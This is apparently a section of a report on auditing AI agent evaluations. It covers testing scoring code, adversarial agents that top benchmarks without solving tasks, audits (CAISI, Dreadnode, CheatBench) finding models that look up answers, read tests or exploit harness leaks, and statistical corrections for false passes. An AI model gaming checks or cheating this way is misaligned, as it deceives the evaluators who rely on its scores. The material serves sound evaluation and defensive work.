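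The software that decides whether a run passed needs the same testing. Every evaluation uses it, but evaluators rarely test it because they treat its result as the definition of success. After finding the database fault, Chen planted seven kinds of defect in scoring functions and ran eight checks on them. Five of the checks look for side effects, such as a result that depends on the order in which runs are scored. The other three score runs that are already known to be right or wrong. A run that does nothing must fail, while the reference solution and a correct answer in an acceptable alternative spelling must both pass.

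The table lists the defects and, for each, the check whose removal would have left some cases undetected.

| Defect in the scoring function | Check that others could not fully replace |
|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | Do-nothing run |
| Restores it only if no error occurs | Check after a forced error |
| Restores the database but not the record of actions | None; several checks overlap |
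| Gives verdicts that depend on scoring order | Scoring in a different order |
| Passes almost everything | Do-nothing run |
| Ignores the database | Do-nothing run |
| Rejects harmless differences in wording | Alternative spelling |

Chen wrote 21 versions of these defects and planted each in three targets: the scoring function for τ-bench's shop tasks, the same function for its airline tasks, and a small artificial system. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the faulty function behaved measurably differently from the sound one. The checks detected 54 of the 57 and flagged nothing in the repaired function. The do-nothing control made 15 detections that no other check made, the most of any check.

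All three misses were the same defect, repeated in each target. The faulty function suppressed its own errors, so the check that relies on a visible error returned "not applicable" instead of a failure. Evaluators should therefore investigate skipped checks as carefully as failed ones.

Chen designed both the defects and the checks, so the 54 in 57 figure doesn't show how often the checks would catch unknown defects. Chen also tried and failed to apply the method to a second, independently built benchmark. The do-nothing run and the reference solution are easy to use elsewhere, but the checks for side effects may need a harness that lets the evaluator inspect and reset its state.

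### A deliberate attacker

Planted faults test only for weaknesses that someone thought of in advance. The most demanding test is to have a person or an agent try to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. This attacker works on an isolated copy of the harness, with the same access as the evaluated agent. Any score above the do-nothing baseline reveals a flaw, and after each fix the attacker tries again.

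A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built such an agent and ran it on eight well-known agent benchmarks. The agent did not solve a single task, but *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 100% on six of them (approximately 100% in one case), about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests computer use.

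The flaws came from the design of the evaluations. A summary of the team's findings on daily.dev lists seven recurring classes:

- no separation between the agent and the evaluator
- answers supplied along with the tests
- scoring software that executes untrusted input
- model judges that read the agent's text without any protection against instructions in it
- text matching that is too loose
- errors in the scoring logic
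- trust in results that the agent's own code produced

A company can use the list to review its harness even if it never hires an attacker. A separate scoring environment, sealed answers and recomputed results address the first two classes and the last. The judge and the text matching need their own known cases, such as a wrong answer that contains the right keywords.

Hao Wang, who led the Berkeley work, also publishes BenchJack, a tool that scans agent benchmarks for ways to hack them, which makes this probe easier to repeat. A clean scan doesn't prove that a benchmark is secure, and a reported flaw still needs a working demonstration because another protection may block the hack.

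### Can be fooled, has been fooled

A measurement that an attacker can fool may never have produced a wrong result for an ordinary agent, so the Berkeley agent's 100% does not mean that published scores on those benchmarks are false. The number of false passes depends on how often agents find and use a benchmark's flaws. Finding that out requires reading transcripts or rerunning the tasks with the flaws repaired.

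Agents use some of these flaws without being told to. Buntz cites METR's 2025 finding that models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed up to 100% of their runs on certain tasks where they could see the scoring function. A flaw is therefore worth repairing before anyone has proved that an agent used it. Checking whether the flaw affected old results is a separate job, and may show that they were not affected.

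Planted bait raises the opposite doubt, because it may provoke behaviour that ordinary work would not. Some *CheatBench* tasks put agents under unusual pressure. In one, the checker rejects the correct number of jigsaw pieces and accepts only a planted number. In another, every valid drawing stays in sixth place, however good it is. In a normal job, an agent would sometimes succeed honestly and have no reason to look for another way.

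Small changes in a test's wording can greatly change how often a model cheats. Phan and colleagues repeated another researcher's chess test, in which a model could secretly consult a chess program. The original instructions described the test as measuring the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do unaided. When the team changed that sentence to mention "other players", the share of games with cheating fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to 0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Each model played only 20 games with each wording, but the drop for Astra is too large to be chance.

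Explicit rules have a similar effect on some models. Adding "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" to the *CheatBench* instructions lowered GPT-6 Astra's overall score from 47% to 4% and Fable 5.1's from 46% to 16%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 75% to 80%. A company whose instructions already contain such a rule probably won't see the rates in the table above. Mantas Mazeika, one of the *CheatBench* researchers, told IT Brew that reminders can work well but that smarter models may find unexpected ways around them (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*).

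The objection has limits, because ordinary work also contains opportunities to cheat that nobody planted. In Cursor's audit, Claude Opus 4.8 copied fixes that were publicly available on the web. Suspecting a trap also doesn't seem to make agents behave better. In *CheatBench*, agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. The runs in which they voiced suspicion may have contained more obvious temptations, so the comparison doesn't show that suspicion increases cheating.

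Bait is most informative when it resembles what the pipeline could meet in real work and is tested with the company's own instructions and harness. Replacing the developer's harness with a general-purpose one raised Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate from 41.6% to 96.6% across nine *CheatBench* categories. A company that changes its model, instructions or harness therefore has to run the probes again.

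## Auditing a sample of runs and correcting the rate

To estimate how many of last month's passes were false, someone has to read a sample of real runs and decide whether the agent met the goal and kept to the rules. The evaluator can then use the findings to correct the success rate for all the runs, including those nobody read. Impossible tasks and planted shortcuts can't provide this estimate, because they only show how a measurement can fail.

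### What a reviewer needs

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, searched its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who report the results, define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. According to CAISI's *Background*, whether a run counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model knew it was doing something wrong. A reviewer can therefore classify a run without guessing at the model's motives.

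CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) lists what each reviewer receives:

- a written rubric of the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count, and an "other" category for anything new
- the full transcript, including tool calls and their results
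- the score the run received and the intended solution to the task

Three models review each transcript. For each suspected case, they give a confidence score from 1 to 10, a reason and the relevant message numbers, so that a person can find the evidence quickly. CAISI averages the scores and reports cases with an average of at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's occasional mistakes but doesn't help when all three overlook the same thing.

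In tasks where the agent has to find a hidden flag, reviewers often mistook the intended solution for a shortcut. They became much more reliable once they had the benchmark's own solutions.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search. People then check the flags and add examples to the rubric. Starting broadly is safer because people can dismiss false alarms but never see the cases that the reviewers missed. When the reviewers disagree, the rubric is often unclear.

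Sometimes the task's rules were the problem. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had told agents not to look up more details about the software flaw they had to exploit. But it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable, since human researchers do that too. The new instructions allow agents to download the code but not to look up analyses of the flaw. They also state that crashing the server by some other method counts as a failure, because agents had passed that way in at least 4.8% of CAISI's runs. The clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms. CAISI advises evaluators to state only the rules they will enforce, since an unenforced rule gives an advantage to agents that ignore it.

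Researchers from CAISI, the UK's AISI, METR and other organisations published a joint guide to this work, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). It recommends first reading some transcripts by hand, including successes that took suspiciously few steps. It also recommends making the reviewer model quote the passage it relies on, because models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. For long runs, *Transect* (2026) offers a tool that turns the transcript into an account of the agent's activities, with links to the original messages.

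The reviewers need testing too. Dubois and colleagues describe a model-based scanner for refusals that matched the correct label in 99% of 400 samples, but refusals are easier to recognise than subtle gaming. Any change of reviewer model requires a new test. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a sound procedure, in which the researchers developed their scanners on one set of transcripts, then froze the scanners and compared their results with human judgments on another set.

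### Why spot checks miss rare gaming

Suppose an agent games 1% of its runs. Someone who reads 50 random transcripts has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding no gaming. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, they would need to read about 300 transcripts, or about 1,000 if the agent games 0.3% of its runs. A sensible way to look for rare gaming is therefore to have models read every transcript and people check the runs that are flagged.

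Checking only the flagged runs gives a lower bound on the number of cases. Suppose reviewer models flag 60 of 1,000 runs, and people confirm 45 of them. People then read a random 100 of the 940 unflagged runs and find 2 more cases. At that rate, the unflagged runs would contain about 19 cases, which raises the estimate from 45 to 64. The estimate is still imprecise, because the 95% Wilson interval for 2 in 100 is about 0.6% to 7%, which puts the total between 50 and 111.

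### Dreadnode's audit of 22 models

Dreadnode, a security company, audited every run in its July 2026 study, *Every Model Cheats*. Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hidden-flag tasks of medium difficulty from Cybench, a public cybersecurity benchmark. The agents could search the web, and many of the tasks came from old competitions with published solutions. Each model attempted each task once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs.

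The audit had four stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript, and then a program searched for suspicious text, such as a competition's name in a web search. The model reviewed again the cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person decided those that remained unresolved. Dreadnode added the program after finding that the model missed evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111.

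The last two pass rates in the table are calculated from the published counts. The table leaves out 23 runs in which one model mostly stopped without trying.

| Instructions | Pass rate | Passed without cheating | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule about cheating | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% | 78 of 210 |
| Told to solve the task legitimately | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% | 30 of 204 |
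| Warned that listed actions mean automatic failure | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% | 11 of 185 |

Without a rule, every model cheated except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which didn't pass any tasks. GPT-5.4 had the most inflated score, with only 2 of its 10 passes achieved without cheating.

The instructions were very easy to add and greatly reduced cheating, but did not end it. Under the strictest warning, eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating. Runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which the agent looked for the flag in its own environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven of the models that searched their environment under the strictest warning had not done so when there was no rule. A company should therefore add such a rule and also block the agent's access to the answer.

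Dreadnode calls the share of tasks passed without cheating the "solve rate" and treats it as a measure of genuine capability. The 26.1% solve rate is a good measure of honest passes, but it understates what the models could do. Without a rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, 8 of them honestly. When told to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 20, all honestly.

Under the strictest warning, Opus 4.8 passed 14 tasks. Dreadnode estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by about 4 tasks by chance, so a drop of 6 may mean that the warning prevented some honest solutions. But among 22 models, one or two such drops are likely by chance. Dreadnode reports in its shorter version that the instructions increased cheating in four models, but attributes the increases to chance in the full paper. The full paper's interpretation is safer, because each model attempted each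 task only once under each set of instructions.

### Why earlier estimates were so much lower

Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs. A later study, Meerkat, found it in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs (16 of 464). Dreadnode's 33.0% includes failed attempts to cheat, so it shouldn't be compared directly with either figure. Counting only successful cheating, Dreadnode's rate is 15.4% of all runs (78 of 506), about 50 times CAISI's rate, and 37.1% of successful runs (78 of 210), about 11 times Meerkat's.

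Part of the remaining difference comes from how Dreadnode and CAISI defined cheating. Dreadnode counted a search that named the competition, even if the agent found nothing useful and then solved the task itself. CAISI counted only solutions that resulted from cheating, and it described its figure as a lower bound.

The tools also differed. Dreadnode's agents had a web-search tool, while CAISI describes agents that used coding tools to get online. Looking up an answer is easier with a search tool.

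Newer models may also cheat more, or be better at finding answers. CAISI traced three of its four Cybench cases to GPT-5 and one to o3, and found none among nine other models, most of them older. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the only model in both studies, and neither found it cheating. This is only weak evidence that the choice of models matters, because DeepSeek-R1-0528 passed just 2 of its 69 runs for Dreadnode.

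Dreadnode suggests that other evaluators' instructions may already have suppressed some cheating. That can't explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI says its instructions did not prohibit agents from looking up Cybench answers online.

Separating these causes would require applying both definitions to the same transcripts, and nobody has done that. Dreadnode also didn't measure its model reviewer's accuracy independently before the study, so its figures have an unknown error. A company can't apply any of these rates to its own pipeline and has to audit its own runs.

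### Estimating the true rate from two samples

Suppose a pipeline completes 1,000 runs in a month, and the verifier passes 700. The company draws 100 of the passes and 100 of the failures at random, and auditors check whether each run met the goal.

| Verdict | Runs | Audited | True successes in the audit | Estimated true successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 700 | 100 | 80 | 560 |
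| Fail | 300 | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 85 | 575 |

The auditors found 20 false passes among the 100 passes, and 5 true successes among the 100 failures. Weighting each group by its share of all the runs gives the true rate:

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 57.5%

Without the weights, the estimate would be 42.5% (85 true successes out of 200 audited runs), which is far too low because failures make up half of the audit but only 30% of all runs.

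The estimate has a standard error because another random draw would have given slightly different counts. For a share a observed in n runs, the variance is a(1 − a)/n. Each group's variance is multiplied by the square of its weight:

√(0.7² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.3² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) = 0.029

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.6 points, either way, so the true rate is probably between 52% and 63%. The verifier's 70% is well above that range.

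If the company wants to know only about these 1,000 runs, the margin shrinks from ±5.6 to ±5.2, because the company has already checked a fifth of them. If the runs stand for a longer period, the 70% is itself a sample result, and the margin grows to ±6.0. Both figures assume that the runs are independent. If the 1,000 runs are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the errors will cluster in particular tasks and the true margin may be much larger. The company should then calculate the interval using the task, not the run, as the unit.

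### Dividing the audit effort

Almost all the uncertainty in this example comes from the passes, because they are the larger group and their results are more mixed. To get the narrowest interval, the company should divide its audits in proportion to

group's share of the runs × √(a(1 − a))

This is 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28 for the passes and 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.065 for the failures. Out of 200 audits, about 162 should go to passes and 38 to failures. This reduces the margin from ±5.6 to ±4.8 points. The company could instead keep the ±5.6 margin and do only about 144 audits.

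The company doesn't know the shares beforehand, but it can estimate them by first auditing perhaps 20 passes and 20 failures. It should always audit some failures, even if they contribute little to the uncertainty, because otherwise nobody would notice if the verifier started rejecting good work.

### Correcting a rate with known error rates

A company may not be able to audit this month's runs but may know how often its verifier errs. It can then solve the formula for the measured rate, m = p·s + (1 − p)·f, for the true rate p. Rearranged, the formula is m − f = p·(s − f), so

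p = (m − f) / (s − f)

For the software company that closed 68 of 100 tickets, with s at 95% and f at 50%, this gives (0.68 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 40%, which is the share of tickets whose bugs the pipeline had actually fixed.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where the number of positive tests differs from the number of ill people. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for a language model that judges another model's work. Researchers usually write it in terms of sensitivity (s) and specificity (1 − f).

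To use the formula, the company needs runs whose true outcome is known, so that it can calculate s from the true successes and f from the failures. The two-group audit can provide these values, but only if the company applies the weights. Of the estimated 575 true successes in that example, the verifier passed 560, so s is 97.4%. Of the estimated 425 failures, it passed 140, so f is 32.9%. With these values, the formula gives 57.5%. If the company uses the raw audit counts instead, s is 80/85 = 94.1%, f is 20/115 = 17.4%, and the "corrected" rate is 68.6%, which removes hardly any of the inflation.

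### Why the correction becomes unstable

When f is close to s, the formula divides by a very small number, so a small error in f has a large effect on the result. In the table, m is fixed at 68% and s at 95%.

| f | Corrected rate | Change if f is really 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | −0.4 points |
| 30% | 58% | −0.6 points |
| 50% | 40% | −1.4 points |
| 60% | 23% | −2.3 points |
| 65% | 10% | −3.1 points |
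| 70% | −8% | −4.5 points |

The rate in the last row is negative, so the three inputs can't all be right. A verifier that accepts 70% of failures and 95% of successes should pass at least 70% of any large set of runs. The mismatch may come from chance, a poor estimate of f or a change in the agent, and reporting the rate as 0% would hide it.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that includes all three sources of uncertainty. If N is the number of runs, F the number of known failures used to measure f, and S the number of known successes used to measure s, it is

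√(m(1 − m)/N + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/F + p²·s(1 − s)/S) / (s − f)

Suppose the software company measured f on 50 known failures and s on 50 known successes. For its 100 tickets, the standard error is 14 points, so the interval around 40% runs from about 12% to 68%. The company can barely rule out its dashboard figure. Even with unlimited tickets, the margin would be ±19 points, because f and s were measured on so few known cases. In this example, the company should label three or four known failures for every known success.

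The correction is only worth using if the judge is quite accurate. Lee and colleagues compared it with having people label a random sample of the same size and averaging their labels. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad work has to be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction can be more precise, even with unlimited judged runs. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

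Other researchers have run into the same limits:

- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction under good conditions. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers resampled whole papers to calculate the intervals, since pairs from one paper are related.
- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled cases for one of the error rates on a film catalogue. Three of the four corrected figures fell below zero.
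- *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined agents that handle real transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged no defects, although people confirmed 23. No formula can recover defects from a judge that reports none.

### Why last month's f can mislead

The correction still works when the true rate changes, as long as s and f stay the same. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, saying that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the work is right. The assumption often fails for an agent pipeline, because tuning can raise f even if the tests stay the same.

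Suppose the software company's pipeline still fixes 40% of bugs this month, but its failures have become harder to detect, so f has risen from 50% to 65%. The measured rate rises from 68% to 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 65% = 77%. If the company corrects the measured rate with last month's f, it gets (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 60%. It would then report a 20-point rise from 40%, more than double the 9-point rise in the measured rate, although the true rate hadn't changed.

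With this month's f, the formula would give 40% again. But to measure that f, the company has to audit this month's runs, and it could then use the two-group estimate directly. The Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore most useful when the agent and verifier are both stable, or for estimating how far off a published rate could be under different values of f.

### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 as a general way to combine a few reliable labels with many cheap predictions. For a success rate, the predictions are the verifier's verdicts and the labels come from auditors. It has four steps:

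1. Calculate the verifier's success rate for all 1,000 runs. Here it is 70%.
2. Draw 200 runs at random from the whole set, without separating passes from failures, and have auditors label them.
3. Compare the two in the sample. Suppose the verifier passed 144 of the 200 (72%), while the auditors found 118 true successes (59%). The verifier was 13 points too high.
4. Apply that difference to all the runs. The estimate is 70% − 13 = 57%.

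The auditors' 59% is already an unbiased estimate, and the verifier's results make it more precise. The verifier passed slightly more of the sample than of the full set (72% against 70%), so the auditors' figure is probably a little high. If the auditors found 29 false passes and 3 wrongly rejected successes, combining their labels with the verifier's results gives a margin of about ±5.2 points, compared with ±6.8 for the labels alone.

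A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the verifier counts:

estimate = auditors' rate + λ × (verifier's rate for all runs − verifier's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the method above, and setting it to 0 gives the auditors' estimate alone. The best λ depends on how closely the verifier's verdicts follow the auditors'. In this example it is about 0.75, so the estimate is 59% + 0.75 × (70% − 72%) = 57.5%, with a margin of ±5.0 points. If the verifier is nearly useless, the best λ is close to zero and the result is close to the auditors' estimate. This is much safer than using the Rogan–Gladen correction, which magnifies errors when the verifier is that poor.

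*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared both methods on biology questions with known answers. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a third model judged the answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with an s − f of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

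| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same s and f for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate s and f | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made a wrong result much worse, and the interval did not reflect this. The same can happen when a company compares two versions of its agent but has measured f on only one. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. On maths questions, where the judge was better and the two models were almost equal, PPI++ came close to the true difference, while the correction with shared error rates again gave Qwen a clear lead. Fiedler recommends publishing s, f and s − f for each model, and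 making weaker claims when s − f is small or differs between models.

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled runs to come from the same population as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if the true rate in the labelled set differs from the rate in the runs being measured. A fresh random sample of this month's runs meets the requirement, unlike old labels or a set of specially chosen hard cases.

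### Conditions for a trustworthy audit

None of these calculations can correct for a badly chosen sample. Someone outside the pipeline should draw the sample at random after the runs have ended, so that neither the agent nor the staff can treat the audited runs differently. A selected run with no usable transcript should stay in the sample, because replacing it would favour the kinds of runs that leave good records. The company can report two estimates, one that counts such runs as successes and one that counts them as failures.

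Auditors also shouldn't choose the next run based on what they found in the last one, unless the method allows for it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying these methods to AI evaluation assumes a fixed sampling plan, though newer versions allow choices that depend on earlier results. Auditors can still investigate a suspicious pattern if they leave the extra runs out of the estimate.

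The auditors should not know the verifier's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this biases the labels towards that verdict. In the two-group sample, the company should mix the passes and failures and remove the scores from the transcripts. CAISI gives its reviewer models the score, but they are looking for gaming, whereas an auditor who estimates how often the verifier is wrong has to reach an independent answer. Dubois and colleagues add that people who label transcripts ideally shouldn't know what result the researcher expects.

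The auditors' pay should not depend on the rate either. Each audited pass in the example represents seven runs, so an auditor who accepts 5 of the 20 false passes as real raises the estimate from 57.5% to 61%. Staff who built the pipeline, or a vendor who bills for each success, have a reason to count doubtful cases as successes.

Finally, auditors make mistakes, and the company needs to know how many. It can mix runs with known outcomes into their work, and have two people independently read some of the other runs. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but both can be wrong even when they agree.

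Suppose the auditors accept 95% of true successes and 5% of failures. Correcting for their errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula raises the estimate only from 57.5% to 58.3%, but it changes what the company can conclude about its verifier. The auditors would be expected to accept 5 of 100 runs the verifier rejected, even if all 100 were failures. The company would therefore have no good evidence that the verifier had rejected any correct work.

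## What retries, tuning and training do to the rate

An audit measures a verifier's errors under the conditions in which the company used it. Suppose a pipeline gets one attempt at each task, and the audit finds that the verifier accepts 6% of failures. The company decides this is good enough for its monthly report, then lets the pipeline try again, up to ten times, until an attempt passes. The tests haven't changed, but the verifier may now accept 47% of the tasks the pipeline fails.

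When a pipeline retries rejected attempts, the verifier's verdict determines which work is submitted as well as how it is scored. This favours attempts the verifier wrongly accepts. Developers also select on the verdict when they keep the highest-scoring version of a pipeline, and training does so by making a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

### Retrying until an attempt passes

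The 6% and 47% come from an example in which the pipeline can solve only half of the tasks. Each attempt at a solvable task has a 30% chance of a true success, and each attempt at any task has a 5% chance of a false pass. The pipeline stops at the first pass and submits that attempt.

With one attempt, the agent passes 35% of the solvable tasks and 5% of the others, so the success rate is 20%. A quarter of those passes are false.

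| Attempts allowed | Success rate | True successes | False passes | False passes as a share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 43% | 31% | 12% | 28% |
| 5 | 56% | 38% | 18% | 32% |
| 10 | 69% | 42% | 27% | 39% |
| 20 | 82% | 43% | 39% | 48% |
| No limit | 100% | 43% | 57% | 57% |

The first few retries are worthwhile because they more than double the true successes. Going from 10 attempts to 20 raises the success rate by 13 points but adds less than one point of true successes. Retries also raise f, the share of failures that the verifier accepts. With one attempt, 85 of every 100 tasks end without a true success, and the verifier passes 5 of those (6%). With ten attempts, 58 tasks end without a true success, and the verifier passes 27 of them (47%).

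Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula that covers this case. If a is the chance per attempt of a true success that the verifier accepts, and b the chance of a false pass, the chance that a task ends in a true success within N attempts is

a / (a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^N)

The first factor is the share of passes that are true, which retrying cannot change. It is 0.30 / 0.35 = 86% for the solvable tasks and zero for the others. The second factor is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1 as attempts increase. Their product, averaged over the tasks, therefore cannot exceed 43%.

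*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on real programs. Models wrote at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Programs that passed the original tests were counted as wrong if they failed HumanEval+, a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models had more wrong programs among their passes. Several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried, because that attempt was right more often than their passing programs were.

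The share of false passes also grew with the number of attempts, even though each new attempt was no worse than the last. Stroebl and colleagues' explanation is that a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a pass is more likely to be false. In the example above, 20 of the 27 false passes after ten attempts come from tasks the pipeline cannot do.

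The best limit on attempts depends on how much harm a false pass does. When Stroebl and colleagues set that harm at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. In the example, if a false pass does as much harm as a true success does good, the total value peaks at five attempts. If the harm is more than three times the good, the company would do better not to run the pipeline.

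These experiments used short tasks, human-written tests and models that are now old. False passes increased sharply with retries for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for others, and the researchers could not explain why. The ceiling disappears if the verifier never accepts a failed attempt. Checkers for formal mathematical proofs come close to this, so a pipeline that writes such proofs can retry as often as the budget allows. Tests for security patches are much weaker, which is why Meta's repair tool could retry until about 60% of flaws no longer caused a crash and still leave most of them without a correct fix.

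### What later work adds

Real tasks vary in difficulty roughly as the example assumes. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems from the MATH dataset in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

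With thousands of attempts per problem, the model produces at least one correct answer on 98% of problems. But when it submits its most common answer to each problem, only about 43% are correct. A developer who published the 98% as the success rate would be describing a system that could pick out a correct answer whenever it had produced one.

Iyengar also confirms that a verifier's f depends on the model it is judging. The original HumanEval tests accepted 31% of the wrong programs by GPT-4o, but only 1.5% of those by the weaker Vicuna-7B. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have more false passes, because that finding measures false passes as a share of all passes, while f measures them as a share of wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 2% of its mistakes pass, while a strong one is right 90% of the time and 30% of its mistakes pass. False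 passes make up 7% of the weak model's passes but only 3% of the strong one's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes. A company that moves its pipeline to a better model therefore has to measure f again.

Adding more model judges may not help either. On one set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and left the share of correct submissions almost unchanged. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of correct submissions by up to 4.8 points. Extra votes make accepted answers more likely to be correct only if they raise the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones, so a company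 should try them on a labelled sample first.

### Choosing the version with the best score

Developers who tune a pipeline usually change the instructions, tools or model, run each version on the same kind of tasks, and keep the version with the highest score. Even if no version games the scoring, the highest score will on average overstate that version's true success rate, because choosing by score favors versions that got lucky (regressional Goodhart).

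Suppose each score is the version's true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The expected share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent advantage is real. Suppose a company tries 20 versions whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points around an average of 60%. It tests each version on its own random set of tasks. The number of tasks determines the noise:

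| Tasks per version | Standard deviation of the noise | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 6 points | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| 267 | 3 points | 67.9% | 64.0% |
| 1,067 | 1.5 points | 66.3% | 65.0% |

The smallest test produces the highest winning score, but the version chosen with it is worse than those chosen with larger tests. The inflation is smaller if all 20 versions run on the same tasks, because an unusually easy set helps every version equally and doesn't affect which one wins.

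The assumption that noise is normally distributed matters when the noise can produce extreme scores. Suppose 19 versions attempt the task without cheating and one has found a file of answers that adds 30 points to its score. That version will almost certainly win, and almost all of its lead will come from the file. In *SpecBench*, for example, the software running a long search discarded a partly working compiler because a table of stored answers scored higher.

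The same problem arises when a pipeline produces many answers and submits the one with the highest score. Iyengar shows that with enough answers, success depends on how often the highest-scoring ones are correct, so a verifier's average accuracy can be a poor guide to success. On the maths problems, submitting the answer with the highest combined score from a group of models was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, the same method was correct only about 43% of the time, worse than a single judge's verdict.

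A public leaderboard also selects winners. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which ranks agents that work through a computer's command line, gives each score a margin of error. In mid-2026 OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 led with 83.4% (±2.2), ahead of Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% (±2.0). That 0.3-point lead is smaller than either margin, so it isn't a good reason for a buyer to prefer the first agent.

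### Harnesses that supply the answers

Tuning the harness can change the success rate a great deal without any cheating. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that replacing Codex with another harness lowered the same OpenAI model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time per task closed the gap, so the rate fell because the second harness was slower, not because the model was less capable. A published rate therefore applies only to a specific combination of model, harness and time limit.

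But a harness can also give the agent answers. The 2026 study *Finding Widespread Cheating*, which introduced the Meerkat audit, found that developers' harnesses had leaked answers into runs. An agent can then produce a gamed pass just by following its instructions.

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes several submissions of this kind. OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, contained encrypted solutions. The Terminal-Bench team removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's tests while setting up. QuantFlow said this was an accidental result of how it had adapted its software, and the team removed the submission but invited it to resubmit. ForgeCode's agent begins by writing a file of instructions for itself, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The team changed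 the results of those runs to zero.

OpenBlock had also changed the time limits in an earlier submission, and said it had not known this was against the rules. The 29.9-point gap between harnesses shows how much a longer limit can matter.

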